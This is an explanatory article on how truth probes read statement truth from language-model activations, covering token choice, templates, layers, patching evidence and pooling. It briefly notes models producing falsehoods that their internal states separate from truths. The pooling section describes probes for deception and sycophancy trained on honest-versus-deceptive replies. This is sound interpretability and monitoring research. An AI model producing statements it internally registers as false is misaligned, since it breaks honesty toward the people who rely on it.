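# Token position, prompt framing and layer choice when reading truth from activations

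## What has to be chosen before truth can be read from activations?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because language models produce false text, sometimes even when their activations separate true statements from false ones fairly well. Two early papers set the pattern for later work. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) fitted a probe without true/false labels. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier on about six thousand labelled statements.

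A language model produces hundreds of activations for even a short sentence, and a probe normally reads just one of them. Anyone using a probe therefore has to choose which token to read at, what text to put around the statement (the template), and which layer to read from.

### From a sentence to a grid

The models here are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." usually becomes eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop, but the count depends on the model, and many models add a marker at the start. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

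Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to each token's existing vector, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most truth probes read from it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

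An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector at one token after one layer. We can write h(i, l) for the activation at token i after layer l, which simplifies the notation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The activations form a grid with tokens as columns and layers as rows. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The sentence about Paris has 8 tokens, so its grid in this model has 8 × 32 = 256 activations, or a little over a million numbers.

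A good part of that grid is useless for the purpose, and the reason is causal attention. In models that write text from left to right, the attention part lets a token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Compare the true sentence with "The city of Paris is in Poland." The first six tokens are the same in both, and nothing that comes later can reach back to them. So the activations at those six tokens are identical in the two sentences, in every layer, and no probe of any kind could use them to tell the sentences apart. That rules out 192 of the 256 activations. Only the columns over the country name and the full stop remain, which is the basic reason why the last token became the default place to read. (The argument fails for some of the models that Burns and colleagues tested, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, where attention runs in both directions.)

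Each new prompt template creates another set of token positions and layers to choose from. Poulis and colleagues compare the bare statement with a version that puts "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. This roughly doubles the number of tokens, to about 16, which gives about 512 activations, one per token per layer. Because attention is causal, the words before the statement can change every activation over the statement itself, while the words after it leave those activations unchanged and only add positions to read from.

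### The probe

A linear probe turns one activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number called the bias, and w · h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is about 0.88. For the Llama model above, the probe has 4,097 numbers in total. The vector w is the truth direction, and moving an activation along it raises the predicted probability that the statement is true.

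Papers differ in how they find w. Logistic regression, the most common method, adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a simpler method, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Burns and colleagues use no labels. They pair each question with two opposite answers and look for a probe whose two probabilities add up to one while staying away from 0.5. Several papers also subtract the average activation from every example and then drop b.

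Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is an exception because it is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its decision boundary can be curved. Using it still requires the three choices about where to read.

### Scores and data splits

Accuracy, the share of statements that the probe labels correctly, depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between "true" and "false". AUROC needs no threshold, because it is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one. Suppose that three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the probe separates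 them perfectly but with the sign flipped.

A classifier's accuracy can be much lower than its AUROC. When Azaria and Mitchell ran their classifier on sentences that the model OPT-6.7b had written itself, the version reading layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.64. It ranked the sentences tolerably well but called too many of them true. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, 0.88, which raised accuracy on the other 70% to 0.71.

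That 30% served as a validation set. In a careful experiment the labelled data fall into three parts:

- The training set fixes w and b.
- The validation set settles whatever the researcher chooses by comparing scores, which can include the threshold, the token, the template and the layer.
- The test set supplies the score to report, once all those choices are final.

Splitting the data into a training set and a test set is enough if nobody uses the test scores to choose anything. Burns and colleagues, for instance, train on 60% of each dataset and test on 40%, with the layer fixed in advance, and Marks and Tegmark split 80 to 20. But with a grid of 256 activations, researchers may be tempted to try many and keep the one with the highest test score. The highest of many test scores tends to be too high, which is called selection bias.

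Both the number of parts the data are split into and the way they are split matter. Azaria and Mitchell train on all their topics but one and test on the remaining one, so a classifier gains nothing from merely learning how one topic is worded. A random split within a single topic is a much easier test.

### What influential studies chose

Marks and Tegmark found their layer by activation patching, which means replacing one activation with the corresponding one from another input and checking whether the model's output changes. Their inputs ended in a claim that Chicago or Toronto is in Canada, and they measured how far each swap moved the model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, computed a variance ratio for each layer, which compares how far apart the activations for true and false statements are with how widely each group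 is scattered. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, read from attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, before their outputs join the residual stream.

The table lists the main set-up in each paper.

| Study | Token | Template | Layer | How the authors picked the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Last token | Question plus each of two candidate answers; 8 to 13 wordings per dataset | Last layer | Fixed in advance, for simplicity |
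| Azaria and Mitchell | Final word | Bare statement | 16, 20, 24, 28 and last, of 32 | Compared all five by accuracy on held-out topics |
| Li and colleagues | Last token of the answer | Question plus answer | Individual attention heads across all layers | Ranked heads by accuracy on a validation set |
| Marks and Tegmark | End punctuation token | Bare statement | 15 in LLaMA-2-13B | Activation patching |
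| Bürger and colleagues | Final token | Bare statement | 12 in LLaMA3-8B | Highest variance ratio |
| Bao and colleagues | Final token | Bare statement (for training) | 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero | Highest variance ratio |
| Poulis and colleagues | Final token | Bare statement, or the same inside "Is the following correct? … Answer:" | All layers | No single pick; one probe per layer |

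Nearly every entry in the token column is the last token, but which token that is depends on the template. In a bare statement, it is normally the full stop. In one of Burns and colleagues' templates, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative and then supplies an answer, it is the word "positive" or "negative". In the longer template of Poulis and colleagues, it is the colon after "Answer". These positions follow different words and have different likely continuations, so anyone who copies "last token" from one paper into an experiment with another template changes the reading position without noticing.

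Layer numbers need similar care because "layer 12" can mean the twelfth layer or the thirteenth. Bao and colleagues count from zero, and some software also counts the vectors that enter the first layer as a separate layer. Relative depth is often easier to compare across models. Marks and Tegmark's layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, and Bürger and colleagues' layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, which has 32, are both three eighths of the way up.

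The columns are also not independent of each other. Marks and Tegmark chose a layer by running a patching experiment on a prompt with two labelled examples and the words "This statement is:" at the end, but they collected activations for their probes from bare statements. This is defensible, since they report that their visualizations look much the same across a broad band of middle layers. However, the patching result does not directly show where the information sits when the statement stands alone.

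### Truth of a statement, correctness of an answer

The table also mixes two targets, the truth of a statement that the model reads and the correctness of an answer that it writes. Poulis and colleagues call these input-truth and output-truth, and treat the research on each as a separate line of work. Marks and Tegmark draw a stricter boundary. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value because it is not a declarative statement.

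When the input is a statement, the researcher writes the text and knows where it ends. The label depends only on the text, so the same dataset works for every model, and the researcher can easily include a true and a false version of each claim. The natural place to read activations is at or after the end of the statement, when the model has processed the whole claim.

Choosing a token position is harder for answers than for statements. The part that makes a response right or wrong may be a single name in the middle of a paragraph, while the last token may belong to a polite closing sentence. The tokens in the part that determines correctness are called exact answer tokens. Azaria and Mitchell point out that in a longer response, the activations at any one point may also carry traces of earlier sentences, some correct and some not. A probe can also be applied at the end of the question, before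 the model has written anything, a position with no real counterpart for statements. Activations there cannot depend on the answer, so the probe can at best predict whether the model will get it right.

The labels also change, because a model's answers have to be graded and a different model will write different answers. Azaria and Mitchell had three people check 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b against web searches. Bao and colleagues train on statements and then test on 20 sampled answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, so their experiment tests transfer from the first target to the second.

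Burns and colleagues and Li and colleagues fall in between. Their inputs look like questions with answers, but the model reads the answers rather than writing them. Li and colleagues use 5,918 such pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with several true and several false answers to each question. When each question comes with both kinds of answer, recognizing the question does little to help a probe tell true answers from false ones. But a model that writes its own answers gets easy questions right more often than hard ones, so a probe can reach a respectable AUROC by detecting easy questions, without detecting anything about the answer itself.

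## Why read at the last word or the full stop?

The usual reason for reading at the last token is that, under causal attention, only this position can draw on every word of the statement. Bao and colleagues justify their choice this way. Poulis and colleagues make the stronger claim that causal attention ensures the final position has aggregated information from the whole input.

Causal attention lets the full stop draw on every earlier token in the statement, but it doesn't ensure that the full stop's activation encodes whether the statement is true. What the full stop takes from those tokens depends on training, which teaches the model to predict the next token at every position. After "The city of Paris is in Poland.", the model might do this quite well by storing only that a sentence about a city has ended, without working out whether the sentence was true. If later text asks about the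 statement, the model can attend directly to "Paris" and "Poland", because their activations are still available.

As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on activations at the final token of statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four probes reached 1.0 with the trained weights. Causal attention gives the final token access to the whole statement in both versions of the model, so this access is not enough to make the statement's truth readable.

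Why would training lead a model to store a verdict at all? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that registers one falsehood can predict later text slightly better. They checked this in news articles whose events annotators had labelled for factuality. About 2.1% of the event mentions were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, roughly double. (This is only a rough stand-in for false statements, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.)

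Ravfogel and colleagues also trained very small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. The attributes were either both correct or both random, so recognizing an error in the first pair helped to predict the second attribute. The models' activations came to separate true from false along a line. But in one variant, every training example was true and the model could also learn where to attend. It soon attended only to the current token, so information about the first pair no longer reached the later positions. Those positions could have used the first pair, but doing so would not have improved the model's predictions during training.

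The case for reading late therefore needs evidence from real models. A probe that scores well on held-out statements shows that truth is readable at a position, but researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find out whether the model uses that information.

### The patching experiment

Marks and Tegmark did this with a prompt that contains two solved examples and one open case. The examples place Tokyo in Japan, marked TRUE, and Hanoi in Poland, marked FALSE. The prompt then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the model has to supply the next word. The experiment goes as follows:

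1. Replace "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. Run the model on this prompt and save the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but swap in one saved activation from the same token and layer of the Toronto prompt. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as the next token.
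4. Repeat this for the other tokens and layers.

Suppose the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE a probability of 0.8 on the unaltered Chicago prompt. The difference in their natural logarithms, TRUE minus FALSE, is about −2.1. If swapping a single activation changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference becomes about +0.7, and the swap has changed the answer from FALSE to TRUE. If the difference stays near −2.1, the model either was not using the replaced activation for this answer or could get the same information from elsewhere.

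The two prompts are identical up to the city name, so swaps before it change nothing. From the city name onwards there are nine tokens, if each word is one token, and LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, which makes 360 possible swaps. The ones with a large effect fall into three groups, which Marks and Tegmark label with letters:

- Group (a) lies over the changed city name and probably represents the city itself.
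- Group (b) lies over the last word of the statement and the full stop.
- Group (c) lies at the end of the prompt and holds the model's answer. When Marks and Tegmark convert these activations straight into next-token scores, words such as "true" and "TRUE" come out on top.

Group (b) is the most relevant to truth probes. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so swapping their activations can affect the output only because attention has carried information over from the city name. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that these activations represent whether the statement is true. For their probes, they use the activation in the group that comes latest in the computation, which in LLaMA-2-13B is the one at the full stop in layer 15. Bürger and colleagues later cite this experiment to justify reading the final token in newer models.

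The swaps alone do not establish the hypothesis, though, because replacing a whole activation also replaces everything else in it that differs between the prompts. The activation at the full stop might only hold a copy of "Toronto", which the model later compares with "Canada". Swapping it would then produce the same effect, even if it did not encode whether the statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark therefore ran a more specific test. They added a truth direction to the group (b) activations, or subtracted it, instead of replacing the activations. They scaled the direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. They learned the direction from statements about cities and applied it to statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means that the model's answers stay the same, and 1 means that it labels false statements TRUE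 as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction computed from the average activations of affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A copied city name could not explain these scores, because the direction came from a different topic.

The direction may still not represent only truth. Marks and Tegmark also learned a direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. That direction has no obvious connection with truth, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the effect. So the experiment gives good evidence that activations at the end of the statement influence the verdict, but weaker evidence about what they represent.

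The patching result also does not hold for every model and topic. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B show group (b) for both cities and Spanish translations, but LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the study, shows it only for cities. Yet when Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the group (b) activations in the 70B model, its answers about Spanish words did change, with scores of 0.81 and 0.95. One possible explanation is that the larger model can use a verdict at the end of the statement but does not always rely on one, because it can also collect the information from earlier words.

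### Punctuation as a summary

A full stop has almost no meaning of its own, but it may still matter for the answer. One hypothesis is that models use closing punctuation to summarize the clause before it, so that later tokens can attend to one position instead of several. The earlier evidence for this comes from research on sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) studied small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Some of its prompts tell a story about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and then ask how one of them feels about an invitation.

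Tigges and colleagues used patching to reverse the feelings in these stories and measured how far the model's preference for "excited" over "nervous" fell. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so that the model could not stop attending to the altered tokens. Swapping the whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the preference by 75%. Swapping the words but keeping the original commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the two commas by 37%. So the commas, which carry no feeling of their own, had about as much influence as all the words before them.

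The influence of punctuation also grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant text between the statement of a preference and the question about it, then compared the effect of swapping the full stops with that of swapping the phrases before them. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no extra text, and 0.63, 0.92 and 1.15 times the effect with 10, 18 and 22 extra tokens. If truth works like sentiment, a model relies on the full stop least when a question immediately follows a short statement. Marks and Tegmark used prompts of this kind and still found a strong effect at the end of the statement, although their group (b) includes the last word.

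Newer models do not all use punctuation this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. They then set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, and counted punctuation as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed. They counted it as sufficient if accuracy held up when they set all the layer's other activations to zero instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in a Gemma model.

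Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about full stops than it seems. These prompts end in a question mark, and the model normally produces its answer at the last token, so that token is bound to be important in the late layers. When Chauhan and colleagues tested full stops separately in GPT-2, they found them necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Setting activations to zero is also a crude intervention, since accuracy may fall just because a zero vector is unlike anything the model normally processes.

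Their other test is closer to Marks and Tegmark's. They took the activation at the first full stop of one prompt, put it into another prompt, and asked about a fact that only the first prompt had stated. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the transplanted full stop was just over 20% in the first layers, jumped to around 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the transplant had little effect in any layer of Gemma. These differences may come from the models themselves or from the fine-tuning, which changed all of GPT-2's weights but made only small, low-rank adjustments to the other two.

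Probes can still work at full stops in Gemma models. Poulis and colleagues read the final full stop in two Gemma 2 models and found that truth directions carried over well between simple statements about cities, including negated ones. A model can hold readable information at a position that it hardly uses for its answers. Patching is therefore a good guide to where to look, but a weak patching result does not rule a position out, because a truth probe only needs the information to be readable.

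### Final word or full stop

Group (b) covers both the final word and the full stop, so patching gives no reason to prefer the full stop. Marks and Tegmark preferred it because true and false statements separated there when they plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. At the final word, these directions sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

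The structure of the residual stream explains this. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the running sum at each token starts from that token's input embedding:

h(i, l) = e(i) + (everything that layers 1 to l have added at token i)

Here e(i) is the embedding, a fixed vector for each item in the model's vocabulary. At the final word, e(i) differs between "China" and "France", but at the full stop it is the same for every statement, so subtracting the average activation removes it. Any variation that remains at the full stop must have come from earlier tokens through attention, directly or indirectly.

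This matters most when the wording of the dataset correlates with the labels. Suppose that 30% of the true statements in a training set end in "China", but only 10% of the false ones do. At the final word, the average true activation minus the average false one then contains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 times the embedding of "China". A probe that uses this difference as its truth direction will tend to classify statements about China as true. At the full stop, the token embeddings are identical, so they cancel exactly. A weaker form of the problem can remain, because attention may copy the identity of the last word to the full stop.

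Careful data design helps at either position. When Marks and Tegmark made false statements about cities, they drew each wrong country at the same frequency as in the true statements, so that "China" would not be a sign of truth. The final word still adds variation unrelated to the label. Given enough examples, a probe trained on labels can learn to ignore this variation, so clusters in a plot do not prove that the final word is a worse place to read. Marks and Tegmark do not compare probe accuracy at the two positions.

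Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, prefer to read the signal at the word that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." They criticize the assumption that the model carries information about the claim's truth forward to later tokens, which reading at the full stop relies on. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, truth is already separable at the attribute, which fits this view. But their sequences contain no punctuation, so this result doesn't show which position would be better in ordinary text.

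The punctuation character seems to matter less than the text before it. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop in a prompt ending in "Answer:". The two versions gave very similar truth directions, especially in the later layers where truth becomes readable. They read the activations after the word "Answer" in both versions, so the experiment does not compare reading at a word with reading at a full stop.

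For short factual statements, the full stop is the better default. It puts the same token at the reading position in every example, which removes one obvious way for a probe to learn the wrong thing. However, the evidence for this is a sound argument about embeddings and an observation about plots, not a direct comparison of probes. Researchers can easily test the final word as an alternative, as long as they compare the two on validation data.

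### When the last token is not the full stop

Code for truth probes often selects the last token by its index, without checking what that token is. Which token it selects depends on how the text ends and how the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) handles the ending.

| How the input ends | What is at the last position | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No full stop | The final word, or only its last piece | The reading varies with the word |
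| A plain full stop | The full stop | Nothing, if every example ends this way |
| A closing quotation mark and a full stop | Sometimes one token for both marks | A different token from a plain full stop |
| A full stop and a line break | Sometimes one token for both, sometimes a separate line break | The plain full stop may be missing |
| Chat formatting after the statement | A marker or line break before the model's reply | The reading is several tokens too late |

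In the simplest case, a dataset has full stops on some statements and not on others, so a last-token probe reads two different kinds of position. If the true statements come from an edited source and the false ones from a script that leaves out the punctuation, the probe can score perfectly just by detecting the full stop. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by adding a full stop to every statement when they adapted CounterFact, a set of factual claims. Poulis and colleagues' statements all end in full stops too.

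Without a full stop, the "final word" also needs a definition. Many names span several tokens, so the last token may be only the end of a country's name, and two names for the same country, such as "the United Kingdom" and "Britain", end in different words. It is also unclear whether a statement without a full stop is finished. "The city of Leeds is in England" could continue with "and the city of Lyon is in France", or with a word that changes the claim.

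In some tokenizers, including that of the Llama 3 models, a full stop and the line break after it can form a single token. Later text normally doesn't change earlier activations, but adding a line break can, because it replaces the full stop with a different token that has its own embedding. A probe trained on bare statements may then be tested on a token that was absent from its training data. Code that searches for the last plain full stop may find none, or may find one in an earlier sentence.

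Models seem to register different kinds of sentence ending. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), a catalogue of learned features, describes several that respond to sentence-final full stops and others that respond to a wider range of boundaries, such as line breaks or a full stop after a closing quotation mark. This suggests that mixing different endings adds variation that the researcher could easily avoid. For instance, Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words end in a quotation mark and a full stop, while those about cities end in a plain full stop. The catalogue does not show, however, that a merged token is worse for reading truth.

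Chat models normally receive each message inside a template, with special markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. Several of these markers may follow the full stop of a user's statement, in which case the last token of the input comes just before the model's reply. Truth may be readable there too, but the activation also reflects the model's preparation for answering, and it is no longer comparable with the activation at the full stop of a bare statement.

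When the model has written an answer, "last token" can mean either the end of the prompt or the end of the answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses chat-formatted questions and records both positions separately. Sadeghi and Becker test instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma on raw text with no chat template. This keeps the reading at the end of the text of interest, but the input is unlike the conversations the models were tuned on.

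Padding can produce a similar error even with bare statements. Software often adds meaningless tokens to shorter statements so that it can process statements of different lengths together. If this filler comes after the text, selecting the last index returns a filler token for all but the longest statements.

Researchers can catch most of these errors by printing the token at the reading position for every example before training the probe, then counting the distinct tokens. For bare statements with closing full stops, there should be exactly one. Locating the end of the statement by its character position in the original text is also safer than counting backwards from the end of the input, because the character position stays correct if someone changes the template. The tokenizer's record of which characters belong to which token also shows whether the full stop shares a token with a line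 break.

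## Is it better to read one token or combine several?

A probe at the full stop uses only that token's activation. Pooling combines activations from several tokens, which could cancel some of the noise in a single reading if the other tokens also carry information about truth. If they carry none, pooling only adds noise, so its value depends mainly on how many of the tokens carry the signal.

### Four pooling rules

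Take a text with T tokens and write h_t for the activation at token t, all in the same layer. A linear probe gives each token a raw score, s_t = w · h_t + b, which is the number that would normally go into σ. There are four common ways to get one score for the whole text:

- **Mean pooling of activations:** s = w · h̄ + b, where h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t
- **Mean pooling of scores:** s = (1/T) Σ s_t
- **Maximum pooling of scores:** s = max s_t
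- **Attention-weighted pooling:** s = w · (Σ a_t h_t) + b, where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_u exp(q · h_u)

For a linear probe with fixed w and b, the first two rules give the same result, because the order of averaging and multiplying doesn't matter. The results differ if the probe applies σ to each token's score before averaging. Raw scores of 6 and −2 average to 2, which σ turns into 0.88, but σ(6) and σ(−2) average to 0.56. Training can also make the results differ, because a researcher may fit w to averaged activations or to the activations at single tokens.

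In the last rule, q is a second vector that the probe learns together with w. The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. If they are all equal, the rule becomes mean pooling, and if one weight is close to 1, the rule amounts to reading a single token. The probe can therefore in principle learn where to read, but this roughly doubles the number of values to fit. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use this rule for deception, among other targets. They train the probe from three random starting points and average the three scores.

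Every rule also requires choosing which tokens to include. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, an instruction tells the model that it is an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the model's reply begins with a fact about Pluto. They pool only the seven tokens of the reply, out of 56 in the input. If they also pooled the instruction, the probe could score perfectly by detecting the word "honest" or "deceptive".

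### How averaging dilutes a signal

Suppose that only one of the T tokens carries any signal, and that the noise is independent across tokens and has the same standard deviation at each. At the token with the signal, true statements score on average d of these standard deviations higher than false ones.

Averaging divides the signal by T, because one token contributes d and the rest contribute nothing. It also reduces the noise, but only by a factor of √T. The separation that remains is

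(d / T) / (1 / √T) = d / √T

If the scores follow normal distributions, a separation of d gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and both are noisy. With d = 4, reading the right token gives an AUROC of about 0.998. With T = 9, the mean has a separation of 4/3 and an AUROC of 0.83. Averaging therefore turns a nearly perfect probe into a mediocre one, although the activations contain the same information.

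Averaging does better when the signal persists across several tokens. If k of the T tokens carry it at full strength, the separation of the mean is kd/√T, compared with d for a single token that carries the signal, so the mean is better once k is larger than √T. With nine tokens, the two methods tie when three carry the signal.

Assuming independent noise makes averaging look better than it is, though. Neighbouring activations in a language model have much in common, since attention copies information about topic and style from one to the next. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, the separation becomes kd / √(T(1 + (T − 1)ρ)). The table gives the results for T = 9 and d = 4.

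| Tokens with signal | Separation, independent noise | AUROC | Separation, noise correlation 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 8.00 | above 0.999 | 3.58 | 0.994 |
| 9 | 12.00 | above 0.999 | 5.37 | above 0.999 |

With correlated noise, the signal has to last for seven of the nine tokens before the mean is better than one good token.

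In a short statement such as "The city of Paris is in France.", only the last two of the eight tokens can reflect whether the country is right. With d = 4 and independent noise, the mean over all eight has a separation of 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.977, which is worse than the full stop alone. Averaging only "France" and the full stop would raise the separation to 5.66. So pooling can help even in a short statement, but only over the tokens that can reflect whether it is true.

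Maximum pooling handles a single informative token much better. In the nine-token example with one signal and independent noise, it has an AUROC of about 0.985. It loses a little because any of the nine tokens in a false statement can score high by chance. But this result depends on the other tokens scoring around zero. Suppose one of them, perhaps a capitalized name, scores around 4 whether the statement is true or false. A true statement then has two high-scoring tokens and a false one has one, and the AUROC drops to about two thirds. The same token would not hurt the mean, because it would raise the scores of true and false statements equally.

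Attention-weighted pooling could avoid both problems if it learned good weights. If q · h_t is 3 at the informative token and 0 at the other eight, the informative token receives 72% of the weight. The separation is then 3.96, almost the full 4. Experiments would have to test whether a probe learns such weights from a few thousand examples.

### A direct comparison

Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with mean and maximum pooling in instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truth, they used TruthfulQA questions, each followed by one true or false answer, and pooled only over the answer. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews, cut to 120 words, and pooled over the whole text. For both tasks, they chose the best probe on one held-out set and compared the methods on another. They kept all the answers to a question in the same set.

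| Target | Model | AUROC at the last token | Change with maximum pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 (not significant) |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 (not significant) |
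| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 (not significant) |

"Not significant" means not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The last token was significantly better in eight of the twelve cases and significantly worse in none. For sentiment, the mean did slightly better in all three models. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment differs because a review expresses it throughout, whereas the truth of an answer becomes clear towards the end. The dilution example predicts the same pattern.

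However, mean pooling lowers the AUROC for truth much less than the example with one informative token would suggest. LLaMA's AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to a separation of about 2.4. If only one token in a nine-token answer carried that signal and the noise were independent, the mean would have an AUROC of about 0.72. Its measured AUROC is 0.941. The comparison is rough because TruthfulQA answers vary in length, but it suggests that several tokens of the answer carry the signal.

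Wording could also explain some of the mean-pooling result. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe again on the averaged activations, which contain the average embedding of all the words in the answer. The probe could therefore pick up words that happen to be more common in true answers than in false ones, a problem that reading at a shared full stop avoids. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.941 comes from wording.

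Sadeghi and Becker note a different caveat about the large losses under maximum pooling. They fitted that probe at the last token only, then applied it to every token in the answer. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and noise, so a direction that works at the end may give them high scores for reasons unrelated to truth, as with the always-high token in the example above. They also tried probes fitted on averaged activations and scored by the maximum, and these never beat the last token either. But they didn't fit any probe on individual tokens from all positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against applying a last-token probe to every token in a text, but it is not evidence that maximum pooling would fail with a probe trained for it.

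### When the signal covers every token

Pooling can work better for detecting deception than for detecting whether a statement is true. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same true fact with its last five words removed, and differ only in the instruction, which comes before the reply. Every token of the reply can therefore reflect the difference, so the mean need not include tokens without signal.

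Bajwa and Poesio test last-token, mean and attention-weighted pooling in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with two ways of fitting the probe. They probe for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, and conclude that the best pooling rule depends on the behaviour and the data. That fits the dilution argument, although they tested only one model. It also means that a result for deception does not settle which rule is best for truth. The deception probe is trained on pairs in which the reply is equally true in both versions, so it learns to detect an instruction to deceive.

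Their two deception test sets differ in what makes an answer deceptive. In the first, the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers, and only the background information makes an answer deceptive. In the second, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ. The signal may therefore be available from the first word of the answer in the first set, but only after a crucial phrase in the second.

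### The case against the last token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a more basic objection to last-token reading than noise. Outside a prepared dataset, nobody knows in advance which token completes the claim, so they argue that a probe should find the relevant position itself.

To show the problem, they trained a probe on the last token of statements about cities, then applied it to every token of several sentences in Llama-3-8B. The probe gave confident classifications at words such as "the", "city" and "of", before there was any claim to classify. They also placed a statement inside a longer text that began with "Hey" and ended with "Is this correct?". In one case, the probe correctly classified the statement as false at the full stop, but confidently classified it as true at the final question mark.

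Under causal attention, these early outputs cannot reflect truth, and a probe trained only on full stops has not been trained on mid-sentence text such as "the city of". Its errors there matter when scanning a text for false claims, but not when reading a known full stop.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative comes from multiple-instance learning, which labels groups of examples rather than single ones. Each statement is a "bag" of token activations. A positive bag contains at least one positive token, though the training data do not specify which, and a negative bag contains no positive tokens. They call their version sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning). "Sparse" refers to the assumption that only a few tokens in a bag carry the signal.

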